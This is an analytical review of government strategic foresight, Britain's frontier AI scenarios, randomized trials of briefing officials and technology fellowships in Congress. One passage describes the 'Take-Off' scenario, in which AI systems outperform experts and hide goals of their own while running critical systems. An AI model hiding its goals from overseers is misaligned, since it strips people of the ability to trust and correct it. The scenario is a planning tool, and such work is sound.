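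Some legislatures have made foresight work mandatory. In 1974 the US House of Representatives told nearly all its standing committees to make forecasts in their own fields. According to the School's interviewees, few do, because nobody holds them to account. A 2015 Welsh law requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions, and a commissioner checks on them. In New Zealand, a 2020 law requires the head of each government department to publish a briefing on long-term threats and opportunities every three years. This should ensure that the briefings are published, but the law does not require ministers to do anything with them.

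### The 2021 study of eight countries

The School and the Government Office for Science chose eight countries from a list of 16 governments and the European Union: Canada, Finland, Malaysia, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. Researchers read the literature, interviewed people in each country, held a workshop with more than 30 experienced practitioners and drew on the School's experience. They looked at Britain separately.

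They concluded that a foresight system lasts when several features support one another: policy-makers who take part in the work instead of just receiving reports, a few regular publications that everyone expects, a central unit with counterparts in departments, and a supply of trained people. No country had them all. A powerful champion often helped, but a system that depended on one person was fragile.

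The list is sensible, but this method cannot show that these features make a foresight system last. The School chose countries partly for the influence it believed their foresight systems had, scoring each from 1 to 5. Canada, Finland and Singapore got 5 for impact, and none of the eight got less than 3. The School calls the scores "subjective" and says it agreed them with the foresight team at the Government Office for Science, so they mostly reflect reputation. The sample also includes no country where foresight plainly failed, and such a country might have had the same features. Britain comes closest, having lost its central units despite a prime minister's backing and a regular defence report on global trends.

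The School admits that there is "limited evidence" about the impact of foresight. Policy-makers told its researchers that they valued the work, but direct links to specific policy changes were much harder to show. Its examples are weak. It says Singapore recovered from the global financial crisis faster and more fully than other nations, but Singapore is a rich trading city that differs from them in many ways besides its foresight unit. In the United Arab Emirates, officials put on a mask to smell what a smoggy future might be like. The School reports that people credited this with a significant effect on climate policy, but it doesn't say which decision changed.

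Some units have resorted to proxies for impact. Policy Horizons Canada measures its influence partly by how many requests it gets, what its users think of its work, and whether it still exists. Requests are reasonable evidence that somebody finds the work useful. Survival is much weaker evidence, because OTA was useful and still closed, and a useless office could survive if nobody closed it.

### The impact gap

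In the OECD working paper *Supporting decision making with strategic foresight*, Monteiro and Dal Borgo attribute the impact gap to governments that explore and make sense of the future but do not connect what they learn with policy action. They list obstacles including short-term thinking, risk aversion, skill shortages, and departments that work separately. They also blame the foresight units, whose products can arrive too late or be hard to use, and which seldom evaluate their own work.

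The OECD later assessed Lithuania, Italy and Malta as they stood in September 2024, using documents, interviews, visits and a survey open to public servants in each country. Lithuania is a useful case because it already had much of what the School recommends. The country had used foresight from the start in drafting a national strategy, Lithuania 2050. Its parliament had created a Committee for the Future, to which the parties often send their leaders or deputy leaders.

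Lithuania had institutions much like Finland's, but Lithuanians told the OECD that changes of leadership could still disrupt the strategy. Research quoted by the OECD found that new governments were not keen to carry out their predecessors' visions and that Lithuania had no "hard mechanisms" to make them consider those visions. The committee also found that reforms often did not survive a change of government. The OECD's one example of a ministry keeping to its strategy was a childcare reform, and after four years the reform's future depended on whether the public still wanted it.

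In all three countries, the OECD looked for existing structures it could use for foresight and combined the assessments with training. Maharjan (2026), writing for the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, credits the project with strengthening foresight units and leading to strategies that visibly drew on futures analysis. In Malta, for example, the education ministry brought teachers, parents and students into its scenario work. But the OECD was assessing governments it had also trained, so this evidence is close to self-report.

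George (2025), in *Embedding Strategic Foresight into Strategic Planning and Management*, found that governments often keep foresight separate from planning, although foresight began as a way to improve planning. One senior official told him, "Everybody loves strategic foresight, and everybody hates strategic planning." George speculates that planning forces managers to make choices and answer for them, while foresight lets them leave their daily work for a while. If he is right, foresight is popular partly because it doesn't commit anyone to anything, which would also help explain why it changes so little.

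Maharjan goes further and says that most foresight units remain isolated from core decisions, including planning and budgeting. A scenario may look decades ahead, while a budget covers one year and a government lasts a few. Maharjan's claim is plausible, and the School's interviewees said similar things in 2021, but Maharjan cites no count of units to support "most". George's case studies rest on interviews with six foresight practitioners in Flanders, Singapore, the European Commission and GAO. Maharjan's brief uses the same four cases and almost the same four headings as George's framework, so the two are probably not independent. A count of the units that have a formal place in their government's budget process would be more informative.

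The World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025) reports a survey, run with the OECD, of 167 foresight experts from 55 countries, recruited through the two organisations' networks and a Dubai foundation's. Two-thirds already used AI in their work, 69% of them for analysing trends, 63% for developing scenarios and 60% for horizon scanning. The benefit these users reported most often was saving time. Only 53% of public-sector respondents felt they had the skills to use AI in foresight, against 93% in the private sector. Because the survey asked about AI use, it does not settle how to get foresight used in decisions. Faster work might help scenarios arrive in time for a decision. But most of the impact gap arises after a scenario is written, and officials who do not use the scenarios they have may not benefit from more.

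### Britain's frontier AI scenarios

In 2023 the Government Office for Science applied these methods to AI for the AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted that November. Its work became annexes to *Frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper for the summit from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The office researched a paper on future risks, which included scenarios, between April and September and published it in October. Its longer *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) is dated January 2024 but was not made public until April 2025.

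The team started from five uncertainties: how capable AI would become, who would own and have access to it, how safe it would be, how much people would use it, and whether countries would cooperate. Giving each one two extreme outcomes produced 32 combinations. The team removed the inconsistent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they thought most varied and informative. In the scenario "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", very capable systems spread quickly through the economy, and one of them may have become too general for anyone to evaluate fully. In "AI Disappoints", progress is slower than expected and investors start looking for the next big thing.

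The scenarios include no action by the British government, so that officials can add their own policies and see what happens. The team also left out largely benign futures, because most of the experts thought governments would have to act to control the risks.

The intended users were government departments and outside experts working on AI policy. The office suggested that they work backwards from a future they wanted, stress-test a policy, or see how a plan would cope with a sudden shock. It also named three areas where action would help in any scenario: reducing bias, improving people's AI skills, and strengthening international collaboration. These are so broad that most departments could probably say they were already working on them. In the obesity project, the office had tested 17 responses itself and reported which ones did badly. This time it built the scenarios but left the testing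 to others, so it stopped before the fourth step, in which someone turns a finding into an option.

There is little public evidence of what departments did next. The Government Office for Science's June 2026 update, *AI Scenarios 2030*, opens by saying that officials used the first set "widely across government" to test policies and explore the effects of AI. That may well be true, but the claim comes from the scenarios' authors, and the opening chapters do not name a department or a policy that changed. Governments signed the Bletchley Declaration at the 2023 summit, but the scenarios were only one part of the preparations. They were also written for a discussion rather than for a particular minister's decision, so it is hard to say what would have counted as success.

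The 15-month delay in publishing the full scenarios was damaging because AI is advancing so quickly. The office's update cites figures from METR, a research group that measures how long a software task AI can complete about half the time. That length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every three months. At that rate, it would have doubled about five times between the scenarios' date and their publication. Software tasks are only one kind of work, and officials may have seen the scenarios earlier, but outsiders could not criticise the full version until it was published.

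The clearest documented change is to the scenarios. The office made job losses a separate uncertainty after reviewers commented on the first set. It also added "Augmented Growth", a more hopeful scenario in which AI mostly helps workers, and allied countries agree on safety standards. It made the new set with the science department and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests AI models. This collaboration is an improvement if the School is right that policy-makers use foresight more when they help to produce it.

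The new set also includes "Take-Off", in which AI systems outperform experts at almost everything from 2029 and hide goals of their own while running critical systems. The office does not estimate how likely any scenario is, arguing that scenarios are for cases of deep uncertainty, which calculating probabilities cannot resolve. This argument has some merit, because a measure that helps in all five futures is worth considering whatever the odds, and ranking the scenarios might tempt officials to plan only for the most likely one. But a finance ministry cannot decide whether to pay for an expensive measure that helps only in "Take-Off" without at least a rough idea of whether the chance of that scenario is nearer 1% or 30%.

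### The defence that foresight changes how officials think

Foresight practitioners reply that their real aim is to change how officials think. One told the School that "reports are what you see on the outside" and only a small part of the work. Monteiro and Dal Borgo list eight things that foresight does for decision-makers, and several are of this kind, such as helping them notice their own assumptions or understand how others see the future. On this view, foresight mainly has conceptual use. For example, an official who has spent a day on a scenario of mass unemployment may ask better questions about a welfare reform a year later.

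This is a reasonable account of how foresight could work, but the evidence that it does is weak. It comes mostly from people who run the exercises or chose to attend them, and people who enjoyed a workshop will probably say it broadened their minds. Weiss looked for this sort of rethinking among congressional committee staff and found little sign of it, although those staff were reading analysis rather than taking part in exercises.

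The Covid-19 pandemic also counts against the defence. Many governments had considered pandemics in foresight exercises and risk registers, but the School found that they had failed to act on them or keep paying attention. In Singapore, however, people thought that earlier foresight work had helped the government prepare. In Malaysia, practitioners said their earlier work on pandemics demonstrated foresight's value, but a correct warning shows only that the forecasters were right if nobody acts on it.

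The School argues that foresight is hard to evaluate because its value appears only when one of the imagined futures arrives. That is true of the policies, but a change in how officials think should be measurable much sooner. A ministry with more applicants than places for a scenario workshop could allocate the places by lottery. Six months later, it could give all the applicants the same draft policy and check whether attendees found more of its hidden assumptions than the others did.

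Stress tests would be even easier to check, because a unit only has to keep dated copies of the policy from before and after the test. Norway stress-tested a revised digital strategy in February 2024, and the OECD says this made the strategy more resilient. Comparing the strategy's before and after copies would show which parts officials rewrote.

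## Field experiments on briefing officials

Economists and political scientists have already run experiments in which they brief a randomly chosen group of officials and later compare what those officials did with what unbriefed officials did. The same method could show whether scenario workshops change how officials think.

The random draw matters because officials who choose to attend a briefing differ from those who stay away. At a Brazilian convention in 2016, mayors with a degree were 15 percentage points more likely than other mayors to attend a session on research. If their towns later collected taxes better, the mayors' education might explain it. A random draw puts about the same share of educated, busy and sceptical mayors in both groups, and tends to balance traits nobody thought to measure. Any later difference must come from the briefing or from luck in the draw, and researchers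 can calculate how big a difference luck would usually produce. A single event, such as the Senate briefing on AI in September 2026, has no comparison group.

A randomized trial can show effects only on the outcome the researchers measured. In the trials below, that outcome ranges from clicking a link to running a new policy, and most of the trials measured something well short of a policy.

### A tax letter in Brazil

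The best evidence that a briefing can change policy comes from that convention. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Brazil's mayors are good subjects because there are thousands of them and each has a lot of power over local policy.

In the first experiment, 764 officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own town. They could then buy the result of a real trial of such a programme in Jamaica, Colombia or the United States. They paid with tickets in a draw for a trip to the United States, offering about $36 worth on average. Officials who saw a result moved their estimates about a third of the way towards it on average, although a quarter did not change theirs. They gave no extra weight to good news or to results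 that confirmed what they already thought.

The officials were worse at judging how much weight to give a particular study. The larger of the two American studies had 38 times as many participants as the smaller one, so on simple assumptions it should have received 38 times as much weight relative to an official's earlier opinion. Officials gave it only 5.4 times as much.

That experiment measured beliefs a few minutes after the officials saw the evidence, while the second measured policy more than a year later. The second study included 1,818 mayors who attended a convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors held by the National Confederation of Municipalities, a non-partisan association. The researchers randomly selected 881 of them to invite to a session on raising local tax revenue and did not invite the other 937.

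The session was about tax reminder letters, which had worked in trials elsewhere. An experienced local instructor talked for 30 minutes, showed the mayors a template letter and told them how much such letters had raised payment. She then took questions for 15 minutes, and the mayors left with a printed brief. Interviewers who did not know the result of the draw phoned the town halls 15 to 24 months later and asked whether the town sent reminders.

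In the control group, 31.7% of towns had the policy. Hjort and colleagues estimate that a mayor's attendance raised the rate by 10.3 percentage points, to 42.0%, which they report as a 33% relative increase (10.31 / 31.7 = 0.325). On that estimate, about one in ten of the towns whose mayors attended would not have had the policy otherwise.

Only 37.9% of the invited mayors came, and the 10.3 points is the estimated effect on those who did. The difference between the two groups, including invited mayors who stayed away, must have been about 4 points (0.379 × 10.3 = 3.9). Dividing 3.9 by 0.379 gives the effect on the mayors who attended, assuming the invitation did nothing for those who didn't. That assumption is not quite right, because the researchers later emailed the brief to the invited mayors who had stayed away, though few clicked on the link.

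The estimate is also fairly imprecise. Its standard error is 5.3 points, so the 95% range runs from about zero to about 21 points. The evidence that beliefs changed is stronger. The session presented 12% as the letters' main effect on tax compliance. When interviewers asked officials in the control towns to estimate the effect, their answers were off from that figure by about 7 points on average. A mayor's attendance reduced the error by a fifth. Estimates by the town's tax officials also improved, although the session was for mayors, so the information seems to have reached them through the mayors or their printed briefs.

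The session may have worked just by telling mayors that such letters existed, and a recommendation without any research might have done as well. Still, ignorance was probably one reason these towns sent no reminders, and campaigners who meet ministers say the same about inaction on AI risk. It was not the only reason, since even at 42% adoption most towns would still send none.

### Cities that ignored their own results

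Thirty American cities were better placed to use evidence than the Brazilian mayors because it came from their own trials. From 2015 to 2019, they ran 73 randomised trials of letters, emails and text messages with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which helps governments test "nudges", or small changes in how they communicate with people. One trial tested whether a simpler letter would get more people to pay overdue traffic fines. City staff helped write the new messages, and the cities dealt with legal and political objections before each trial began.

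DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024, *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*) then spent a year asking every department what it had done with the results. The cities had adopted the tested change in 20 of the 73 cases (27%).

| What was true of the trial | Adoption if not | Adoption if so |
|---|---|---|
| The message had a statistically significant benefit (compared with no benefit or harm) | 25% | 30% |
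| Its effect was in the top third (compared with the bottom third) | 17% | 38% |
| The city had an above-median population | 22% | 32% |
| A staff member from the trial still worked there | 19% | 33% |
| The city already sent a message of this kind | 12% | 67% |

When DellaVigna and colleagues analysed these factors together, only the last was statistically significant. Cities usually kept a trial's improvements to a letter they already sent (14 of 21 cases), but they usually stopped sending letters that a trial had introduced (46 of 52 cases). They also dropped two new messages that had raised the outcome by more than 20 percentage points.

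Before the results came out, 118 people forecast them, mostly researchers but also some government workers and nudge-unit staff. Their forecast of the overall adoption rate, 32%, was nearly right, but they expected evidence to matter much more than it did. They predicted 13% adoption for the trials with the smallest effects and 49% for those with the largest. They also predicted that an existing message would add 11 percentage points to adoption, when the actual difference was 55. Government workers came closest on this, predicting 22 points.

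DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap to organisational inertia. A department that already sends a letter has someone whose job is to send it, and that person only has to change the words. A new letter needs a new routine, and after the trial nobody sets one up. Postage costs do not explain the gap, which was about the same for messages sent online. Differences in how well cities are run do not fully explain it either, because it also appears between trials in the same city. City employees said it would help most if their leaders made adoption a priority, and they rated stronger evidence and simple reminders as the least helpful.

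This part of the study is weaker evidence about causes than the Brazilian experiment. The lotteries decided which residents got which letter, but not which cities already had letters, so the departments that had them may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure. However, those differences would have to be large to explain a gap of 55 points, which hardly changed when the researchers controlled for policy area, staff seniority and many other factors. They also reanalysed the Brazilian data and found a larger effect in towns that already sent taxpayers some kind of message, though a different statistical model could account for that.

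Many of the five steps had succeeded in these cities. Officials had received the finding and had a finished option that their own lawyers had seen. In 14 of the 15 cases where staff could still recall the result years later, they recalled it correctly. Yet the cities got only about a third of the available improvement and lost the rest at the last step. Some of the learning spread in other ways. In 22% of cases, staff reported that the city had used the idea in a different message or had gone on to run its own trials, and this was more common after a statistically significant result.

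### Bills and social media posts

Trials with legislators tend to measure what they write or say, because a legislator can only propose, argue and vote, while a mayor can order that a letter be sent.

The most ambitious of these trials took place in the US Congress in 2019. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* describes the pilot, which matched researchers with ten congressional offices and produced 79 requests for briefs, speakers and other help. The requests showed that offices wanted research, but not that they used it. *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* reports the full trial, in which Crowley, Scott and colleagues randomised 96 offices and 226 researchers. Trained staff asked each office in the treatment group what it was working on in child and family policy, then coached researchers who knew the subject and arranged for them to meet the office. The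 control offices got publicly available research materials, and the control researchers got an ordinary training course.

Over the next six months, the 96 offices introduced 2,029 pieces of legislation. Of these, 405 concerned children and families, and 108 of those contained language about research. Compared with the control group, 23% more of the matched offices introduced a bill with such language and 21% fewer introduced one without it. The two groups were about equally likely to introduce bills on children and families, so matching seems to have changed how offices wrote their bills rather than whether they wrote any. The groups had not differed in the six months before the trial.

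The language is harder to interpret. An office might build a bill around a study, or it might add a citation to a bill it had already written, which would be symbolic use. The coders would have counted both, and they also counted bills that only called for more research. Most bills never become law, and Crowley and colleagues did not follow these to a vote.

The survey results are weaker. Matched offices rated research 7% more valuable for understanding issues (conceptual use), but no more valuable for shaping policy directly or defending a position. The positive result has a p-value of 0.04, meaning that luck alone would produce a difference this large 4% of the time. If the three comparisons are independent, luck would produce at least one such result about 12% of the time (1 − 0.96³ = 0.115). The researchers seem to have changed as well. Those in the control group had less contact with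 policymakers as the trial went on, while those in the treatment group roughly kept up their contacts and learned more about lobbying rules.

Matching takes a lot of staff time, and some of the same team tried a method that needed less during the Covid-19 pandemic. In *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (SCOPE), Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 3,034 American state legislators on health committees to receive research by email and 1,016 to receive nothing. Over about a year, each legislator in the first group got up to 75 short emails with links to fact sheets of one or two pages. Each email was sent under the name of the fact sheet's author and included an offer to answer questions. The team chose subjects that legislative staff had been asking about, such as overdoses and child abuse during the pandemic.

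The outcome was the number of social media posts about Covid that contained any of roughly 200 research phrases, such as "data shows". Legislators who got the emails wrote 24% more of these posts, in a model that accounts for the 70% of legislators who wrote none. The raw averages over 16 months were 1.59 posts for legislators who got the emails and 1.36 for the control group, a difference of about one post for every four legislators. This is a small change for up to 75 emails, but emails cost little to send, and the control group may have picked up some of the research from colleagues.

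Scott and colleagues did not check whether the posts were accurate, so a legislator who misused a statistic would have counted as a success. Because the control group got no emails, the trial also can't show whether the careful choice of subjects mattered or whether any regular email from a university would have had the same effect.

### Who gives the briefing

In 2016, two people briefed members of a legislature in the American South on the same 16 bills about military veterans. One worked for the legislature's veterans' caucus. The other was a disabled veteran and former legislative intern who campaigned on these issues and knew many of the members. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, used a lottery to decide which legislators each of them would brief and on which bills. Both gave the same information face to face and got nearly all the meetings they asked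 for.

The staffer's briefings raised the share of legislators who publicly co-sponsored a bill by about 4 percentage points, while the advocate's had no detectable effect. The staffer's raw advantage was over 10 points, but he had been assigned more favourable bills by chance, and correcting for this removed most of the gap. In the same legislature a year earlier, similar briefings by the same staffer had raised co-sponsorship by about 5 points, or 60%.

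Camp and colleagues also ran three trials in a northern state, in which a college's lobbyist and the president of a trade association emailed about 200 legislators on funding for higher education. The emails had no detectable effect either, but the trials were a poor test. The emails asked legislators to tweet their support, and in the last trial no legislator in either group did.

The southern trial is the best evidence in this section for Jack Clark's view that the messenger matters even when the message stays the same. But it compared only two people, so the staffer may have been better at briefing. If the result is right, most groups that warn about AI are at a disadvantage, because they come to legislators from outside with a cause, as the advocate did. The staffer was also more available to answer questions than a visitor would be. The trial tested only single briefings, so it can't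 show the effect of a long placement inside an office.

### Stories, numbers and names

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) describes the only one of these trials that was about AI. In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, the researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some offices got a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition system misidentified him. Others got facts with a link to a fact sheet, and the control group got only background on the think tank. Each email also stressed either economic competition or ethics, which made six versions.

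*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports an experiment with emails about AI sent to state legislative offices. Compared with control emails, stories raised engagement (clicking a link, or signing up for or attending a webinar) by 34% and expert information raised it by 28%, a gap too small to show that either works better. Ethical arguments worked as well as economic ones in both parties. Offices responded more if their state had not yet passed a law on AI. Legislatures with few staff, which most needed help, responded less than those with plenty.

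Tests of other formats show that officials respond differently to the same material. *Strategies for effective dissemination of research to United States policymakers* reviews a study in which Brownson and colleagues tested four styles of policy brief on the same research. State officials found all four clear and believable but disagreed about which were useful, partly depending on their jobs. In *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022) varied whether emails about childhood trauma included economic evidence and figures for the legislator's own state, and the effects depended on the legislator's party. Scott and colleagues cite experiments in which legislators opened more research when the email made clear that it concerned their state. These results give AI groups a reason to mention the legislator's state at the start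 of an email if they want it opened, but the studies did not measure whether any of this changed a decision.

Two questions that matter a lot for AI remain open: whether naming an author helps, and whether officials do more with "a 10% chance by 2030" than with "unlikely but possible". SCOPE put a researcher's name on every email, so it had no comparison without one, and none of these trials compared numbers with words in this way. The closest evidence on the second question is the mayors' weak response to sample size. Hjort and colleagues cite a similar finding by Vivalt and Coville, that policymakers respond too little to the width of a confidence interval. Officials seem to take in the main number and pay much less attention to how sure anyone is of it. A forecaster who gives a range should therefore probably explain what the official ought to do differently at each end of it.

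### From tax letters to AI risk

Hjort and colleagues chose reminder letters because they are cheap, easy to carry out and politically harmless. Few serious proposals about frontier AI are all three. Nobody at the Brazilian convention gave a talk opposing the letters, whereas an AI developer will send its own experts to argue against a rule that delays the release of its model, because the delay costs it money.

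The evidence also differs. The mayors learned what had happened when other governments sent the letters. People who warn of an AI catastrophe have no past catastrophes to count and no trials of their remedies, so they must rely on tests of models and on argument. An official can accept every test result and still doubt that the results predict anything, which is a harder problem than not having heard of a good idea.

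The trials are still relevant to some findings about AI. Suppose a test shows that a model can exploit a particular flaw in hospital software. The flaw can be repaired, some office is already responsible for repairing it, and engineers can check that the repair worked. A briefing on this finding would resemble the session in Brazil and might well succeed at a similar rate. A briefing used to ask a government to limit how fast companies train new models would have very little in common with that session. The more a request resembles this second case, the less we can learn from the trials about its chances.

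The finding about existing routines may carry over better, since AI agencies have the same sort of departments as cities. If it does, a group that wants hospitals to prepare for AI-assisted attacks could ask for a new question on a form hospitals already fill in, such as a yearly security return. A separate AI preparedness report would be more likely to go unadopted, like the new letters. But adding questions to existing forms may not be enough for the worst risks, because it cannot give a government a power it lacks, such as the power to stop a model's release.

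The results of the AI email trial are probably out of date. In 2021 many legislators had thought little about AI, so an introductory email could tell them something new. AI policymaking in the United States also looked bipartisan at first, but that may have changed. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) studies the triggers that can turn such an issue into a partisan one. Once legislators know what their party thinks about AI, a neutral briefing may influence them less.

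### Advice in the form officials receive

In February 2026 the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting launched a competition that tried to fix the fourth step, turning a finding into an option. Its forecasters wrote five forecasts about the next 18 to 24 months, covering AI agents, jobs in British finance and IT, a possible crash in AI markets, autonomous weapons, and biological threats that involve language models. Entrants chose one forecast and wrote to a Secretary of State as if they were the minister's adviser. They followed a template of a few pages, giving the background, up to three options with their costs, risks and means of delivery, and a recommendation, and they could include doing nothing as an option.

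The competition drew 29 entries. One covered India's exposure to a crash in the market for AI chips, and another covered British military doctrine for autonomous weapons. The judges came from Britain and the United States and had experience in fields such as energy, national security and AI policy. The Swift Centre planned to help the best entrants get their advice to decision-makers.

The organiser justifies this format by dividing policymaking into eight stages. Someone identifies a problem, campaigners and researchers publicise it, and officials start monitoring it, then tell their leaders. The leaders ask for options, the officials write advice, a leader decides, and officials carry out the decision. The organiser thinks that most AI safety work stops after the first two stages and is a literature review with suggestions that avoid the awkward parts. An official with 15 minutes to read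 and 48 hours to make a recommendation can do little with that. Handing over finished advice, or even a draft law, would skip the stages where ideas get lost or distorted.

Much of this is persuasive. The Dutch epidemiologists' reports that ended with "something must be done" had the same fault. The instructor in Brazil brought a template for the letter. The format also requires the writer to state how likely the event is and how much the policy would change that likelihood, information that the British government's AI scenarios deliberately left out.

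But the American cities are a serious problem for the idea that a finished product gets around institutional delay. The cities had tested finished products on their own residents, and their own staff had approved them, yet they kept only 12% of the new ones. They lacked a routine for sending the letter and a leader who cared whether it went out, and better drafting would not have fixed either problem.

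There is also no evidence yet that the competition led to a decision. The organiser reports being "incredibly successful" in going straight to the later stages, but does not name a law or policy that resulted. The judges' grades show which entries experienced people thought were good, but an official might still ignore all of them.

The Swift Centre could test its format by writing up one forecast both as an ordinary report and as advice with options, then sending each version to randomly chosen state legislators under the same name. A year later it could count the bills that contained one of the proposed measures. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in Brazil, from 32% to 42%, it would need roughly 350 legislators in each group, and far more if most of them never opened the email. There are enough state legislators for this, but there will always be too few ministers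 in charge of frontier AI to run the same test on them.

The organiser's own criticism of think tanks suggests that trust may matter more than format. The organiser says the Centre for Policy Studies, a British think tank close to the Conservative Party, has written the same type of report for years but has far more influence when its friends in the party are in government. If that is right, a mediocre report from someone the minister already trusts will usually have more influence than an excellent three-page brief from a stranger.

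## Technical advisers placed inside governments

Experts can win an office's trust by working there. An embedded adviser works inside the deciding organisation, on its business and under its supervision, whereas an outside adviser writes to it or visits. The caucus staffer who briefed southern legislators about veterans' bills was roughly an embedded adviser, though that trial tested only single briefings.

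An adviser inside a legislator's office can read a bill while it is still a draft and a bad definition is easy to fix, whereas outsiders often first see it after the office has announced it, when a correction is embarrassing. Insiders also know which bills are likely to advance and when. *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* (Shorr, 2018) reports interviews with ten fellows from TechCongress, a programme that lends technologists to Congress for a year. One fellow chose to work on amendments to attach ideas to bills that already had decent prospects.

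Fellows take longer to earn their colleagues' trust. Another fellow thought he had made extra work for his colleagues at first, because they had to fix his work, but said he had since become "a guy they can trust". Fellows and supervisors agreed that a newcomer could take on real responsibility within a month or two.

In return, the adviser owes the office loyalty. An adviser on a senator's staff can object to a bill in private but may then have to help with it anyway, whereas an outside researcher whom the senator ignores can publish the finding or try another senator. One fellow described success as "doing something cool that the boss gets credit for". An adviser's influence is hard to prove because their name doesn't appear on the work.

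Insiders can also help other people's findings reach decision-makers. Interviews and a survey by Harvard's Belfer Center found that committee staff often evaluate technical information and connect their committees with outside experts.

### Three American fellowships

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) runs the oldest of the three programmes, which has placed scientists and engineers in Congress and federal agencies for more than 50 years. AAAS's *Program History* reports nearly 4,000 current and former fellows, who serve for a year at a time, and about 30 partner scientific societies. In 2023 AAAS also assembled a "rapid response" group of six AI specialists. One was Kiri Wagstaff, a computer scientist who had worked on Mars rovers at NASA. Wagstaff (2026) writes in *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress* that she interviewed on 15 August,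 received a job offer on 18 August and flew to Washington on 30 August.

TechCongress has placed nearly 140 technologists in Congress since 2015, including 15 in January 2026, according to Khan's *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*. *From Fellows to Staffers* (TechCongress, 2025) reports that 30 of the program's first 130 fellows became permanent congressional staff and five more were about to, 27% in total. TechCongress considers this its clearest form of success because it wants Congress to start hiring technologists itself. An office that hires a fellow has to pay the salary, so hiring is better evidence of usefulness than praise is, though it doesn't show that the fellow changed a decision.

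The Horizon Institute for Public Service, the newest of the three, focuses on AI and biotechnology. In a job advertisement, it said it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and planned to place 35 more in 2026. Some of them went to think tanks, so fewer worked inside government. Horizon pays the fellows' salaries and benefits, while the host organisation directs their work, according to a call for applicants published by Opportunity Desk (2026).

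### What fellows do in the life of a bill

Fellows spend less time on bills than TechCongress (2026) suggests when it tells applicants that they will research policy, write legislation, build coalitions, and prepare hearings and markups, the sessions in which a committee amends a bill. Of Shorr's ten fellows, seven had used letters from members of Congress to agencies or companies to get things done, six had worked on hearings, and five had used meetings in the office. Only two had worked on bills and one on amendments. A newcomer can quickly learn to write a letter, but drafting and passing a bill is harder and takes much longer.

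Fellows seemed especially useful in meetings with lobbyists and other visitors, where they acted as what Shorr calls "polite-but-firm bullshit detectors". One fellow phoned other offices to talk them out of technology proposals that the fellow thought misguided, and sometimes succeeded. An evaluator who counted laws would miss these successes, because they produced no legislation.

Shorr's evaluation is good evidence of how fellows spend their time, but poor evidence of whether they make a difference. Shorr interviewed the fellows and seven supervisors, four Democrats and three Republicans. He worked on the evaluation with TechCongress's founder, and says that it did not probe for weaknesses as an ordinary evaluation would. Some suggestions for improvement went into a separate, confidential report. The supervisors had also chosen to host fellows, so they were unlikely to say that this was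 a poor choice.

TechCongress' *Our impact* claims more, listing achievements that range from "helping organize" a Senate hearing with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to "driving enactment" of a law that bans imports from China's Xinjiang region. The first is easy to believe, but the second depends on what Congress would have done without the fellows, and TechCongress gives no evidence about that there.

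A better-documented example is the Consumers LEARN AI Act, which came out of Wagstaff's year with Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat. Her job included drawing up ideas for AI legislation, and Kelly gave feedback and set priorities. Wagstaff's *Artificial Intelligence Policy and Literacy Work* says she then worked with a team to research and draft this bill and build support for it. The bill would require the Secretary of Commerce to write a national strategy for teaching consumers about AI and to run a public campaign on what AI can and can't do and how to avoid being deceived. Kelly and a Republican, Mike Rounds, introduced it on 30 July 2024, eleven months after Wagstaff flew to Washington. A House version followed in September. The bill returned in May 2025, combined with another bill on AI education, but Wagstaff's February 2026 overview of congressional action on AI does not include it.

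The record shows who received the idea, what they did with it and how long it took, which is more detail than most cases provide. The evidence that Wagstaff made the difference is her own account, though she claims only part of the credit. However, her year was nearly over when the senators introduced the bill, and a bill needs someone to push it for much longer than the time she had left. A literacy campaign also doesn't threaten anyone's business, so this case, like the tax letters in Brazil, provides little evidence of how an adviser would do with a proposal to delay a model's release.

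The AI specialists of 2023 and 2024 served in a Congress that passed several AI measures, including pilot programmes and a prize for watermarking, but Wagstaff counts no AI regulation among them. A fellow works for one member or one committee, while a bill needs a majority in both houses. A good adviser can help one senator receive, understand and believe a finding and turn it into a bill, but may still have very little effect on whether the other 99 senators vote for it.

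### Why comparing offices misleads

Comparing offices that host fellows with offices that don't is a misleading way to evaluate fellowships, because offices that want a technologist usually care about technology already. In Shorr's sample, interviewees attributed seven of the ten decisions to host a fellow to committee assignments, and a senator whose committee oversees the technology industry has to deal with AI with or without a fellow.

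Suppose 30 of 100 offices care about AI, and each has a 50% chance of introducing an AI bill in a given year, with or without a fellow. The other 70 each have a 10% chance. If 20 of the interested offices take fellows, about 10 of them will introduce a bill. Of the 80 offices without fellows, about 12 will (10 × 0.5 + 70 × 0.1 = 12), or 15%. Fellows would seem to have more than tripled the rate, from 15% to 50%, even though they had no effect in this example.

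Horizon's fellows also decide which hosts to approach, and most get several offers. They presumably prefer offices where they expect to get something done.

The trial that matched researchers with congressional offices avoided this problem by using a lottery, but it gave offices meetings with researchers rather than a colleague for a year. The AAAS programme may offer a fairer comparison group. According to Wagstaff, its 36 congressional fellows chose from about 90 openings, so roughly 54 openings got nobody from the programme. Those offices may have been worse places to work, but they also wanted a fellow, which makes them much more like the host offices than Congress as a whole is.

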